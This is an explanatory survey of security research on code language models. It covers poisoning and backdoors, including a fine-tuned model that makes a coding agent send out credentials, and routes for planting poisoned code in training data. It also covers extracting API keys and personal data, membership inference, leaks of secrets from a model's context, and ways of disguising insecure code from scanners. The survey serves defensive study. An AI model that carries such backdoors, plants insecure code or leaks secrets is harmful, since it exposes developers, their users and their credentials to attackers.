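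| Length of trigger | Higher for clearly longer triggers; for CodeT5+ with 0.05% poisoned, the average went from 2.4% to 29.6% |
| Rarity of the trigger's words | Slightly higher for rarer words, though the link was weak |
| Batch size (examples per update) | Fell from above 80% with one example to below 5% with 32, at 0.1% poisoned |
| Passes over the data | Very low for the first three passes at low shares; in one case it then fell from over 90% after four passes to about 25% after ten |
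| Randomness in choosing words | Lower with more randomness when few examples were poisoned, almost no change when many were |

The fall after too many passes resembles what Aghakhani and colleagues saw, and memorising the poisoned examples is probably the explanation here too.

Batch size has the largest effect in the table, but it is hard to interpret. With one example per update, each poisoned function gets its own update, while in a batch of 32 the clean functions dilute its effect. But larger batches also mean fewer updates in total, so the model learns less overall. With a batch size of 32, PLBART had barely learned to summarise. Its score on BLEU-4, which measures how closely a summary matches a human-written one, was 2.7, compared with about 18 for normal training. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still summarised fairly well, so undertraining can't explain the whole effect.

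One experiment comes closest to testing whether the share or the number of poisoned functions matters. With 0.01% of the training set poisoned, the attack never worked when the set had 10,000 functions, only one of them poisoned. At the same share, a set of 200,000 functions contained 20 poisoned ones, and the attack worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with every type of trigger. The experiment also kept the number of poisoned functions at 20 while changing the size of the training set. When the trigger was the same line of code in every poisoned function, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on both models with 300,000 functions. PLBART resisted the attack throughout.

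On the full set of 454,451 functions, though, the attack mostly failed. The best combination of model and trigger succeeded 14.1% of the time, and the other five combinations stayed below 3%. The abstract describes this as successfully implanting backdoors, which overstates the result. A 14% success rate could still hurt someone, but it doesn't match the constant effect that Souly and colleagues found.

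The two studies may be compatible. Souly and colleagues also found a threshold, somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and 20 functions may be close to the threshold for these code models. Near a threshold, a moderate amount of extra clean data could make an attack fail. The code results also vary erratically, which suggests that chance had a large effect. On CodeT5, for example, the rule-based trigger did worse with 250,000 functions than with the full set.

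A more recent test did plant insecure code. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for Semgrep, fine-tuned an open model to write code vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough, and the work took about an hour and cost under $100. Ten is a poor estimate of what an outsider would need, because Paxton-Fear ran the fine-tuning herself and her examples didn't have to survive in a dataset that somebody else had collected and cleaned.

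She also found larger models easier to compromise. In 2024, Chen and colleagues had instead concluded that backdoors in code models tend to weaken as the models grow. The newer evidence is against that conclusion, but to settle the question, researchers would need to plant the same insecure code in code models of several sizes and vary only the amount of clean data, which none of these studies did.

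### Getting into someone else's training data

An outsider has to rely on model developers collecting the poisoned code. The attacker can contribute it to a popular project, where a maintainer must first approve the change. The attacker can also publish a new project and make it look popular, since developers often use popularity to choose which projects to collect. GitHub stars are a weak safeguard because promotion services sell them, along with other signs of interest from accounts created for the purpose.

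One project can supply 20 functions. Wang and colleagues found that half of the projects in the Java part of CodeSearchNet, a standard research dataset, contributed at least that many. But they describe this route as expensive and uncertain, because the attacker can't make anyone collect the project. Publishing a complete poisoned dataset gives the attacker control over the share of poisoned data, but developers have to choose a dataset from an unknown source, and most prefer ones from a few well-known institutions.

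Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found ways to make it almost certain that poisoned data enters some datasets. The publishers of many of the largest datasets distribute a list of web addresses rather than the data itself, and each user downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. An attacker who gains control of a listed address can change the content after the publisher has checked it. Other datasets use snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, and an attacker can time an edit so that the snapshot captures it before a moderator removes it.

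They studied these attacks on ten datasets. Souly and colleagues cite that study's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models, which is well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's training text.

Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. A publisher can include a digital fingerprint of each item so users can tell if it has changed, and Carlini and colleagues contributed a patch that adds this check to the most popular download tool. People who build datasets from snapshots can take them at unpredictable times, or wait long enough for moderators to undo bad edits. For code, the changing-address problem seems less important, because an attacker who owns a project can already put anything in it. The timing attack could matter more for a respected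 project whose maintainers would remove a bad change within hours.

Fine-tuning uses fewer clean examples than pretraining, and less training follows it to weaken a backdoor. Developers often pay outside contractors to write fine-tuning data, and an attacker could try to become one of them. Souly and colleagues note that there is much less research on whether this is feasible than on poisoning the web. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code is similarly exposed if an attacker can already add code to its projects.

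Some researchers doubt that these attacks are practical. *ShadowCode* (2024) objects that developers usually get their data and pre-trained models from trusted institutions. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) adds that outsiders can't normally reach a large model's data or training process, and says this is why recent research has moved towards attacks during use or light customisation. These are good arguments against attacks that need access to the training run, but they are weaker against poisoned public code, because a trusted institution that copies millions of projects from the web didn't write them and can't read them all.

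### Altered models for download

Instead of getting poisoned data into a developer's training set, an attacker can publish a poisoned copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. In July 2023, researchers at Mithril Security demonstrated this by distributing a poisoned model, PoisonGPT, on Hugging Face.

On October 6, 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, a demonstration of a poisoned model connected to a coding agent. According to Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 125 poisoned examples and ran it in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. When the prompt contained a trigger phrase, the model generated a command for the agent to run that would steal passwords and keys. In a complete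 test, the agent sent dummy credentials to the researchers' server.

The backdoor activated on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger, and the model made the expected request on all 50 that did not. Computing cost less than $50. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the researchers trained only about 43 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model.

Perfect scores on only fifty prompts of each kind don't rule out a failure rate of a few percent. Codex CLI also doesn't use this model by default, so a victim would have to install it. The attack needed an environment that allowed both the command and the outgoing connection, and the demonstration didn't establish which of Codex's permission settings would have stopped it. The planted behaviour was also theft rather than writing a flaw into the user's program.

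*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how Mada altered five open-weight models of different designs so that they inserted malicious code into particular codebases. Mada wrote for AISLE, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, but Tran and colleagues' academic results also show that model poisoning works on more than one kind of model.

Many people install models that a stranger has altered. A popular example is "abliterated" models, which someone has edited so that they stop refusing requests. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 of them on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. There is no reason to think that most of them contain backdoors, but their users have accepted that an unknown person changed the parameters, and a download page can't show whether removing refusals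 was the only change. Connecting such a model to a coding agent is also easy. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that Codex CLI supports two common tools for running local models, and that the altered model could just as well come from a company's internal collection or from a colleague.

### Does cleaning or later training dilute the poison?

Model developers remove duplicates, filter out low-quality files and often train in several stages. Each of these steps could weaken a poisoning attack that worked in a simpler experiment.

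Deduplication would stop someone who uploads one poisoned file 250 times. It would probably do less against documents like those Souly and colleagues used, because each had different ordinary text and different gibberish. But an attacker who avoids repetition to get past deduplication may need more examples. In the summarisation study, triggers that varied from one function to the next were harder for a model to learn.

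How well filtering works depends on what the poison looks like. A quality filter could plausibly catch documents that end in random tokens, so a careful developer might filter out the gibberish attack. Insecure code is harder to filter by quality because it can look like competent work, and attacks like TrojanPuzzle are built to get past static analysers. Souly and colleagues didn't test their attack against filters and leave this to future work.

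Further training on clean text does weaken at least some backdoors. When the researchers continued training the model that switched to German, the attack's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, and they didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. That missing test is the biggest gap in the evidence on whether poisoning public code would work. But someone who publishes an altered model can add the backdoor after those stages, so it only has to survive any changes made by whoever downloads it.

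### Has it happened?

Researchers made all the poisoned code models described so far, either for experiments or to demonstrate a risk. They include no confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a deployed code model so that it wrote insecure code for its users. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset either, though that statement is now more than three years old.

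This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a successful attack could go unrecorded. A planted flaw can look just like an ordinary one, so a company that found one would normally fix the line and move on.

But attackers might not bother with poisoning, because ordinary malware is a better way to steal credentials quickly. In October 2026, someone tampered with the Claude Code extension without touching a model. Help Net Security reported that the added code sent the attacker the names of up to 40 settings on each computer that looked like passwords, keys or access tokens. Someone who poisons public code has to wait for a model developer to collect it, train on it and release the model, and then for the right programmer to accept the right suggestion. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who can wait years and wants flaws in many programs at once.

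## What private information can be drawn out of a code model?

An attacker may be able to extract passwords from a code model if its training data contained them. Programmers accidentally leave secrets in their code, and model developers then collect that code for training. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub projects, with thousands of new ones leaking every day.

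A code model can leak four kinds of private information.

| What leaks | Example | Where the model got it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A function from a company's pricing system | Training data |
| Credentials and personal data | A database password or a developer's home address | Training data |
| Membership | The fact that a certain file was in the training data | Training data |
| Context | A key in a settings file that the assistant has open | The current prompt |

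Training-data extraction recovers code, credentials or personal data from the training set. Membership inference reveals less, since the attacker already has a file and learns only whether the model trained on it. Context leaks don't depend on training, so they can happen even with a model that has memorised nothing.

### Why models memorise

A model can lower its training loss on most code by learning general rules, such as that programs usually close the files they open. But no general rule predicts an API key, a string of random characters that identifies a customer to an online service. If each character is drawn at random from 16 possibilities, a model that has never seen the key has at best a 1 in 16 chance of predicting each one. To get its loss on the key below this chance level, the model has to store the key in its parameters.

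Repetition makes memorization more likely because the training loss is an average over all the examples. One copy of a file among a billion has almost no weight in that average, while a hundred copies have a hundred times as much and push the model more strongly towards the same text. Public code contains many duplicates because programmers copy whole projects and paste the same functions into many files.

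Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, found that OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was more likely to memorise code that had duplicates in its training data. The Python functions it reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the training data the researchers searched, compared with 0.2 for the functions it didn't reproduce. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model memorised less.

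A model can produce code that appears in its training data without having memorised it. Any competent Python model will write `for i in range(10)`, for example. Under one stricter definition, a string is *k*-extractable if it is in the training data and the model produces it when prompted with the *k* tokens that came before it. The string also has to be long enough that a coincidence is unlikely.

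### How exposed is a secret?

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced a measure called exposure in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). Suppose a six-digit code appears in the training data. A tester who can see the model's probabilities works out how likely the model is to write each of the million possible codes in the same place, then sorts them from most to least likely. The exposure of the true code, in bits, is

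exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(number of candidates) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank of the true secret)

If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) − log<sub>2</sub>(1), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000, the middle of the list, it is about 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list.

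An exposure of 1 bit is not a sign of memorisation, because a model that had never seen the numeric code would still have a one-in-two chance of ranking it in the top half. Such a model would rank it first only once in a million tries. The test works best when the tester chooses a code at random and plants it in the training data, since a real person's code might rank high just because it is a common choice, like 123456.

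A secret can have high exposure even if the model rarely prints it in normal use. The true code could be the most likely of the million candidates while the model nearly always writes a placeholder such as `YOUR_CODE`. Measuring exposure also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't show. An API key with 32 characters from an alphabet of 16 has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, too many to rank, so a tester would have to estimate its rank.

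### Memorised code

The first large measurements of memorization in code models are from 2023 and cover models that are now old. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 20,000 outputs of 512 tokens each, prompting the model with only the start-of-text marker. The outputs contained over 40,125 different snippets that were identical to passages in the training data.

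Anyone who can run the model can produce such outputs, but checking them required access to the training data, which is public for CodeParrot. The total also includes a lot of harmless text. Of the 381 sampled snippets the researchers read, 277 contained documentation, such as licence notices, and 239 contained working code. But they also found a public internet address with its username and password.

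An attacker without the training data can still pick out outputs that are probably memorised. Yang and colleagues ranked outputs by measures such as low perplexity. With three of their four measures, over 97% of the top 100 contained memorised text. They then ranked outputs from InCoder and StarCoder, two models already used in products, and searched GitHub for the top 100 from each. They found matching code for 81% of InCoder's outputs and 75% of StarCoder's.

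In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) extracted 47% of their samples from CodeGen-Mono-16B, a Python model with 16 billion parameters. They chose the samples for being easy to extract, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of its training data the model had memorised.

The researchers took 150-token passages from Python files that had at least five duplicates on GitHub. They gave the first 100 tokens of each passage to a smaller model from the same family and kept the passage only if that model produced the last 50. They then tested each model on 1,000 of these passages, giving it only the middle 50 tokens and asking for the last 50. The attacker could only send queries, but had to know the true text that came before the target.

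The set-up is better for comparing models than for estimating risk. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that larger models memorised more, that code models memorised less than models trained on prose, and that blocks of data, such as dictionaries, leaked more than ordinary code. Programmers often keep secrets in such blocks, which puts those secrets at greater risk. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), a later study of Java code, also limited its test of pre-training data to samples that appeared more than three times, so neither study can show how often a model reproduces a file that exists only once.

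### Memorised logic

A company may care more about what its code does than about its exact text. If a model reproduces a secret pricing formula with new variable names and a different kind of loop, it still reveals the formula, but a search for matching text won't detect the leak.

In June 2026, Meeus and colleagues tested whether four open models could reproduce functions from their training data. They selected functions that a language model judged to contain meaningful logic, such as business rules. They then gave each model the first line of a function and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, and had it write the rest.

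A coding agent then invented about ten test inputs for each function and ran the original and the model's version on all of them. The match counted as functional memorisation if three conditions held:

- The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their text was different enough to escape a standard check for copying.
- A reference model, usually an earlier version that hadn't yet trained on this data, failed to write an equivalent function.

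The last condition matters because a good model can write many functions correctly without having seen them. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for certain cities. The trained model wrote a differently structured function with the same values, and its output matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, while the output of the reference model's function matched on none.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% that the trained models reproduced almost word for word and the reference model did not. The text check missed 92.2% of the functions that the tests on OLMo-3-32B flagged.

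These rates might be slightly too high, because the trained models had seen more code of every kind than the reference models and may have matched some functions by being better at coding in general. Functions whose logic OLMo-3-32B reproduced in different code had an average of 83 variants with a similar meaning in the Python training data, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. The model may therefore have learned ideas that many programmers had written down, which makes the result less alarming for a company with a unique algorithm in a private project.

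Running the tests takes two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues also had a language model judge the code without running it. The best judge found 68% of the functional matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. Only about 2% of the functions in this test were true matches, so roughly two in five of those it flagged would be false matches.

### Personal data

In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) tested the Codex model behind GitHub Copilot with access only to its output. They sent it prompts related to personal information, looked for the answers on GitHub and checked the matches by hand. The leaks tended to be indirect, with a prompt about one person producing details about someone else closely connected to that person in the training data. A person who typed only their own name into the model and found nothing could therefore still have their details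 leaked by a prompt about someone else.

In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues tested five newer models in May 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model for code that handles personal data and then for tests of that code. A test needs sample values, and a model may fill them in with details it has memorised. This table shows the average count per model.

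| Stage | GPT models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests requested | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Details that a language model judged plausible | 1,489 | 1,457 |
| Details that also appeared on GitHub | 302 | 195 |
| Details that two researchers confirmed as real | 106 | 80 |

The confirmed leaks come to 1.8% of the requested tests for the GPT models and 1.3% for the DeepSeek models. When Ge and colleagues tried the *CodexLeaks* method on the same models, 1.6% of responses contained a confirmed detail that could identify someone, such as a name or an email address. With their own method, 2.3% did.

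A match on GitHub is much stronger evidence of a leak for some details than for others. The GPT models had their highest rate of confirmed leaks on dates of birth, at 5% of tests. But there are only about 29,000 dates in 80 years, so a date that the model made up will often belong to someone on GitHub. The researchers could check that the date on GitHub was real, but not that the model had learned it there. A model is less likely to produce a real email address or secret key by chance. Of 400 tests that asked for a secret key, eight produced a confirmed key on the GPT models and six on the DeepSeek models.

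The prompts also included realistic fragments of the kind of detail the researchers were looking for, and a model could have built some matches partly from those. Without the fragments, the method found only 58% of the same leaks. Ge and colleagues call their count a conservative lower bound because people may have deleted the original files from GitHub since the models trained on them. Deletions would hide some real leaks, but chance matches would add false ones, so the true number could be higher or lower.

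### Telling a real key from an invented one

A model trained on thousands of API keys can generate a string that has the right opening characters and length but was never a real key. A criminal can try the generated strings to find out which are real keys, but researchers usually can't, because using a stranger's key may be illegal.

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether completion tools such as GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer would reveal keys the researchers already knew about. They took GitHub files that contained credentials, removed the credentials and had the tools fill the gaps. They then discarded answers with the wrong format, compared the rest with the history of public projects and checked a limited number to see if they still worked. An attacker using this method needs only the tool's output and the code that surrounded the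 key, but someone who has that code often has the key as well.

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* that a model's probabilities differ between real and invented keys. They used this difference to build DESEC, a method that steers a model towards the real ones. DESEC works on open models, but commercial services normally hide the probabilities it needs.

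In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues described an attack for cases where the attacker sees only text. The attacker trains a local model on the target's answers, searches that model for keys, and filters out strings that look invented. Invented keys tend to be more repetitive than real ones.

In the controlled tests, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on code snippets, each containing a key they had planted. They used 100 keys for each of five providers and then tried to recover them from the models. The table shows the average number recovered out of 100.

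| Model | Asking the model directly | With the local model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.2 | 49.4 |

Planting the keys makes it possible to tell which ones are real, but it also means these numbers aren't a natural leakage rate. The fine-tuning data was almost entirely snippets containing keys, whereas in normal training a key is a tiny part of a huge collection and may appear only once. The attacker's prompts also resembled the code around the planted keys. The tests do show that the new attack is only modestly better than asking the model directly.

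Even with the filters, most candidates were fake. Under the best conditions for the attack, about 24% of the candidate Google keys were real, but only about 2.4% of the OpenAI ones were. An attacker would have to try roughly 40 candidates to find one working OpenAI key, and a provider might notice so many failed attempts.

### Six keys from deployed systems

Zhao and colleagues make a separate, more serious claim that their attack recovered real keys from systems people use. They report three keys from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. Five were for DeepSeek's service and one for Google's. A GitHub search found all six in public code. The researchers didn't try to use any of them.

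The matches are unlikely to be luck, since a DeepSeek key is about 35 characters long and a random string of that length would almost never match one on GitHub. But there are explanations other than memorisation. Programmers publish a lot of code that models wrote, so if a model often invents the same fake key, people may have copied it from the model to GitHub. A coding agent that can search the web could also have looked a key up. The short account of the test doesn't rule out either possibility. A stronger test would show that each key was on GitHub before the model's training data ended and that the model had no access to search.

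The six keys are reasonable evidence that deployed models sometimes repeat keys from public code. They don't show how often this happens, because Zhao and colleagues don't report how many queries they sent or how many candidates failed the GitHub search.

The harm from a leaked key is also uncertain. A search of public code can only confirm keys that are already public, and an attacker could have searched GitHub for those directly. The owner may have cancelled the key long ago, or it may have been an example that never worked. A leak does more damage if the owner deleted the file but kept using the key, because the model may still hold a copy that GitHub no longer shows.

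The worst leak would be of a key that was never public. Amazon trained CodeWhisperer partly on its own private code, and Meeus and colleagues note that model developers increasingly train on users' coding sessions. The GitHub search would not find a key leaked from such data, so the researchers would count it as invented. Developers can mask secrets and personal data before training, but Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) found in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that masking reduces leaks without preventing them.

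### Copying the model itself

The local model in the attack by Zhao and colleagues is a small example of another kind of theft, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities through its public interface. The attacker sends many prompts, saves the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them, using the ordinary training loss with the target's output as the right answer *y*. The attacker never learns the target's parameters, but gets a model that behaves similarly on the kinds of prompts collected. The attacker can query this copy without being banned or charged and can see its probabilities, so methods that need white-box access will run on it. A copy is limited by the answers it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues copied only how their targets filled in keys. Copying a model's general programming skill is far harder, and their results don't show how much it would cost.

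### Was this file in the training data?

Both code owners and attackers can use membership inference. A programmer might use it to check whether a company trained on their project without permission, while an attacker might use it to check whether a model was trained on a particular firm's private code before spending money trying to extract it.

The basic clue that a file was used in training is that models tend to do better on files they have trained on. Perplexity alone is a weak test, because simple, conventional code is also easy to predict. In *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023), Yang, Zhao and colleagues, largely the same team that studied CodeParrot, combined several clues. They attacked CodeGPT, a small completion model they had fine-tuned on 12,934 Java files. The attacker could see only the model's output but already knew 20% of the training files.

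Gotcha first trains a surrogate model on those known files. Because the attacker knows which code the surrogate was trained on, they can use its outputs to train a classifier to distinguish that code from code it wasn't trained on. The classifier's inputs are the start of a piece of code, its real continuation and the model's continuation. The attacker then gives the classifier the target model's continuations to predict which code was in the target's training data.

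Gotcha recognised 95% of the training files and wrongly flagged 10% of other files, while older methods did little better than guessing. It worked about as well on five other small models. It was less effective when the target model sampled at random from several likely tokens instead of searching for the most likely continuation.

Half of the files in this test were in the training data. If only 1% had been, about nine in ten of the files Gotcha flagged as training data would have been false positives. The result also depends on the attacker knowing a fifth of the training set, which is plausible for public code but unlikely for a company's private collection.

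A membership inference test can also give misleading results if the member and non-member files differ in some other way. Suppose a researcher uses files from before a model's training cut-off as members and newer files as non-members. Some of the newer files will use a library that didn't exist before the cut-off. A classifier could get a high score by checking which library a file uses, without learning anything about the model.

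Yang and colleagues took both members and non-members from the same collection of Java projects, which should avoid most of the problem with dates. But one of their results suggests that the two groups differed in style or content. When they hid the target's output from the classifier and showed it only the code, it flagged 65% of members and 27% of non-members. These rates should have been equal, because nothing the classifier saw depended on what the target had trained on. Adding the output made the classifier much better, so the target does seem to leak membership, but some of the 95% probably comes from differences between the files.

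### Secrets in the current context

A coding assistant may have a settings file containing passwords in its prompt while it works on an unrelated task. In the simplest leak, the model copies a password into its answer or the code it writes. An attacker can also try to cause this with indirect prompt injection.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found a less obvious leak. They gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but it still affected their answers to harmless requests.

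Models seem to leak a secret mainly by avoiding the value they have to protect. If a model must keep the digit 7 secret, for example, its answers to unrelated requests for numbers might contain too few 7s. One answer reveals almost nothing, but the pattern becomes clear over many answers. An attacker can learn a model's patterns in advance by giving it made-up secrets and training a second model to guess them from its answers.

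The attack recovered every two-digit secret tested on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered whole four-digit secrets 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the best results from many combinations of prompts and methods, so a typical attempt would do worse. The attack never did better than chance on secrets of four or more digits against GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, two of the eight models tested.

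A stricter instruction made the leak bigger. The attack guessed 5% of the digits correctly, no better than chance, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a one-line instruction to keep the number secret, and 64% when it had a long confidentiality policy. A developer who responds to a leak by adding more warnings to the prompt could therefore make this kind of leak worse.

The attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the model's instructions specify which value to protect. Longer secrets are also much harder to recover. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41% of digits correct, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the errors were independent, an attacker would get all eight digits right less than once in a thousand tries. An API key is several times longer and usually contains letters too, so these results don't show that someone could recover one from an assistant's ordinary answers.

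An attacker who can also inject instructions is much more dangerous. In a test on a realistic personal assistant, Fairoze and colleagues recovered complete US Social Security numbers in about 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model gave the number when asked directly. They didn't test coding assistants, but these also read text from strangers while their prompts contain secrets.

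## Why do tests, scanners and reviewers miss the resulting defects?

A flaw in a model's suggestion does no harm until it reaches released software. Before release, many teams test the code, scan it with a static analyser and have someone read it. A planted defect, meaning a flaw caused by an attack on a code model, has to get past all of these checks.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flaw that tests, scanners and reviewers might miss. A developer building a website with Flask, a Python toolkit, wants a page that greets a user by name. The page is a template with a gap for the name. A clean model suggests code like the first version below, and a poisoned model suggests code like the second.

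```python
# Safe
return render_template("profile.html", name=name)

# Unsafe
page = open("templates/profile.html").read()
return jinja2.Template(page).render(name=name)
```

Both versions are valid Python, and both produce the same page for a user called Ann. They differ when the name contains HTML, the markup that tells a browser how to display a page. The safe version escapes the name, turning any markup into plain text, and the unsafe version doesn't. If a user signs up as `<b>Ann</b>`, the safe page displays those exact characters, while the unsafe page displays Ann in bold. Someone who can add bold type can also add a script that will run in the browser of anyone who opens the page, which is called cross-site scripting (CWE-79).

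### Tests

Developers usually write tests for what a program should do. A test for this page might request it for Ann and check that the response contains "Hello, Ann". The unsafe version passes because it produces that greeting, and the test doesn't check whether the page also allows something the developer didn't intend.

Test coverage, which many teams measure, is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It doesn't reveal these defects either, because an ordinary test runs the unsafe line and the coverage report then counts that line as tested.

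A test that used `<b>Ann</b>` as the name and checked that it appeared as plain text would catch the flaw, but a developer who thought of that test would probably have noticed the unsafe call as well. Some security tools automatically send hostile input to a running website, but they can only test the pages and fields they find.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that passing functional tests is little evidence that a program is secure. Thirty professional developers each wrote three small programs, and 20 of the developers used a poisoned assistant. When the researchers tested whether the programs worked, 89 of the 90 did, but 62 of those 89 contained at least one of the flaws the researchers were looking for.

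### Static analysers

A static analyser compares code with a list of rules. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, studied the rules for 247 flaws and found three main kinds:

- **String matching** looks for a risky name, such as that of an outdated hash function.
- **Constant analysis** checks a fixed value, such as the length of an encryption key.
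- **Dataflow analysis** follows untrusted data from where it enters the program to where it could do damage, such as an unescaped template.

All five scanners in this study had a rule for the unsafe template call, and they caught every plain version of it that the poisoned models wrote. So a team that runs one of these scanners on its finished code has a good chance of stopping an attacker who uses the plain form.

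Scanners' coverage of other flaws is less complete. The researchers examined 15 in detail. Bandit, a free Python scanner, had no rule for five of them, Snyk Code had none for three, and SonarCloud had none for two.

CodeBreaker, the attack in the study, uses GPT-4 to disguise insecure code and then poisons a completion model so that it suggests the disguised version. The table shows how often each tool missed the disguised code. The ranges exclude flaws for which a tool had no rule.

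| Tool | Template flaw missed | Range across the 15 flaws | Did the researchers tune the disguise against this tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Bandit | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Snyk Code | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| SonarCloud | 100% | 94% to 100% | No |
| CodeQL | 92% | 62% to 100% | No |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 10 tries | 4 to 10 of 10 tries | Yes |

The researchers kept only code that Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code had missed, so the 100% figures for those tools result from how the code was selected. These figures show that flaws of this type can be disguised from the tools, but not that the tools miss every such flaw. SonarCloud and CodeQL are the fairer test, and they still missed most of the code.

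Disguising the template call didn't make the poisoning less effective. In one test with a text trigger, 178 of 400 completions contained the disguised call after one pass over the training data, compared with 154 for an attack that used the plain call.

These results are from 2024, and both the scanners and GPT-4 have newer versions or successors. A more recent test suggests that scanners still miss many flaws, even when nobody has disguised them. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran six scanners, including a 2026 version of CodeQL, on 90 pieces of flawed code from clean models. Their own tool had formally proved each flaw by finding a specific input that would cause the fault. The scanners missed 88 of the flaws and caught the other two only because the same code also contained a different risky function.

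Most of these flaws were arithmetic errors. For example, a C program might calculate how much memory it needs by multiplying two numbers and get a result too large for the computer to store. No suspicious name or setting appears in the code, so a scanner has to work out which values are possible. The test didn't cover cross-site scripting. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the tool they used as the benchmark. A proof that some input causes a fault also doesn't show that an attacker could supply that input in a real program. The test is good evidence that scanners have large gaps, but it doesn't establish 88 out of 90 as a general miss rate.

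### People

Developers see a suggestion before any tool does and can reject it. Oh and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether developers would.

The researchers gave ten of the 30 developers a code generation tool, which writes a whole snippet from a description in English. Another ten got a completion tool, which finishes code as the developer types, and the last ten got no AI tool. All of them could search the internet. They had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up a website's numerical address by running a system command. The researchers asked them to store the social security numbers securely, but didn't tell them the main purpose of the study or that the AI tools were poisoned.

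The first figure in each cell below is the share of developers whose code had the flaw. The figure in brackets is the share who got it by accepting the poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode (ECB) | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
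| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers with the generation tool mostly skimmed the suggestion, checked that it worked and moved on. The completion tool did less damage because most of its users looked for an example online first. They already knew what they wanted to type, so they ignored the suggestions rather than reading them more carefully. Four developers in the group without a tool wrote safe code because they found the same web page, whose example happened to use a secure key and a secure mode.

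Nine in ten developers wrote the SQL injection flaw whether they used the poisoned generation tool or no AI tool at all, so poisoning changed where the flaw came from but not how common it was.

No group used an unpoisoned assistant, so the study can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of having an assistant. Earlier studies of ordinary assistants disagree. Oh and colleagues cite Perry and colleagues, who found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code, and Sandoval and colleagues, who found that the assistant didn't increase serious security bugs. The bracketed figures don't have this problem, because they count only flaws that came from the poisoned suggestions.

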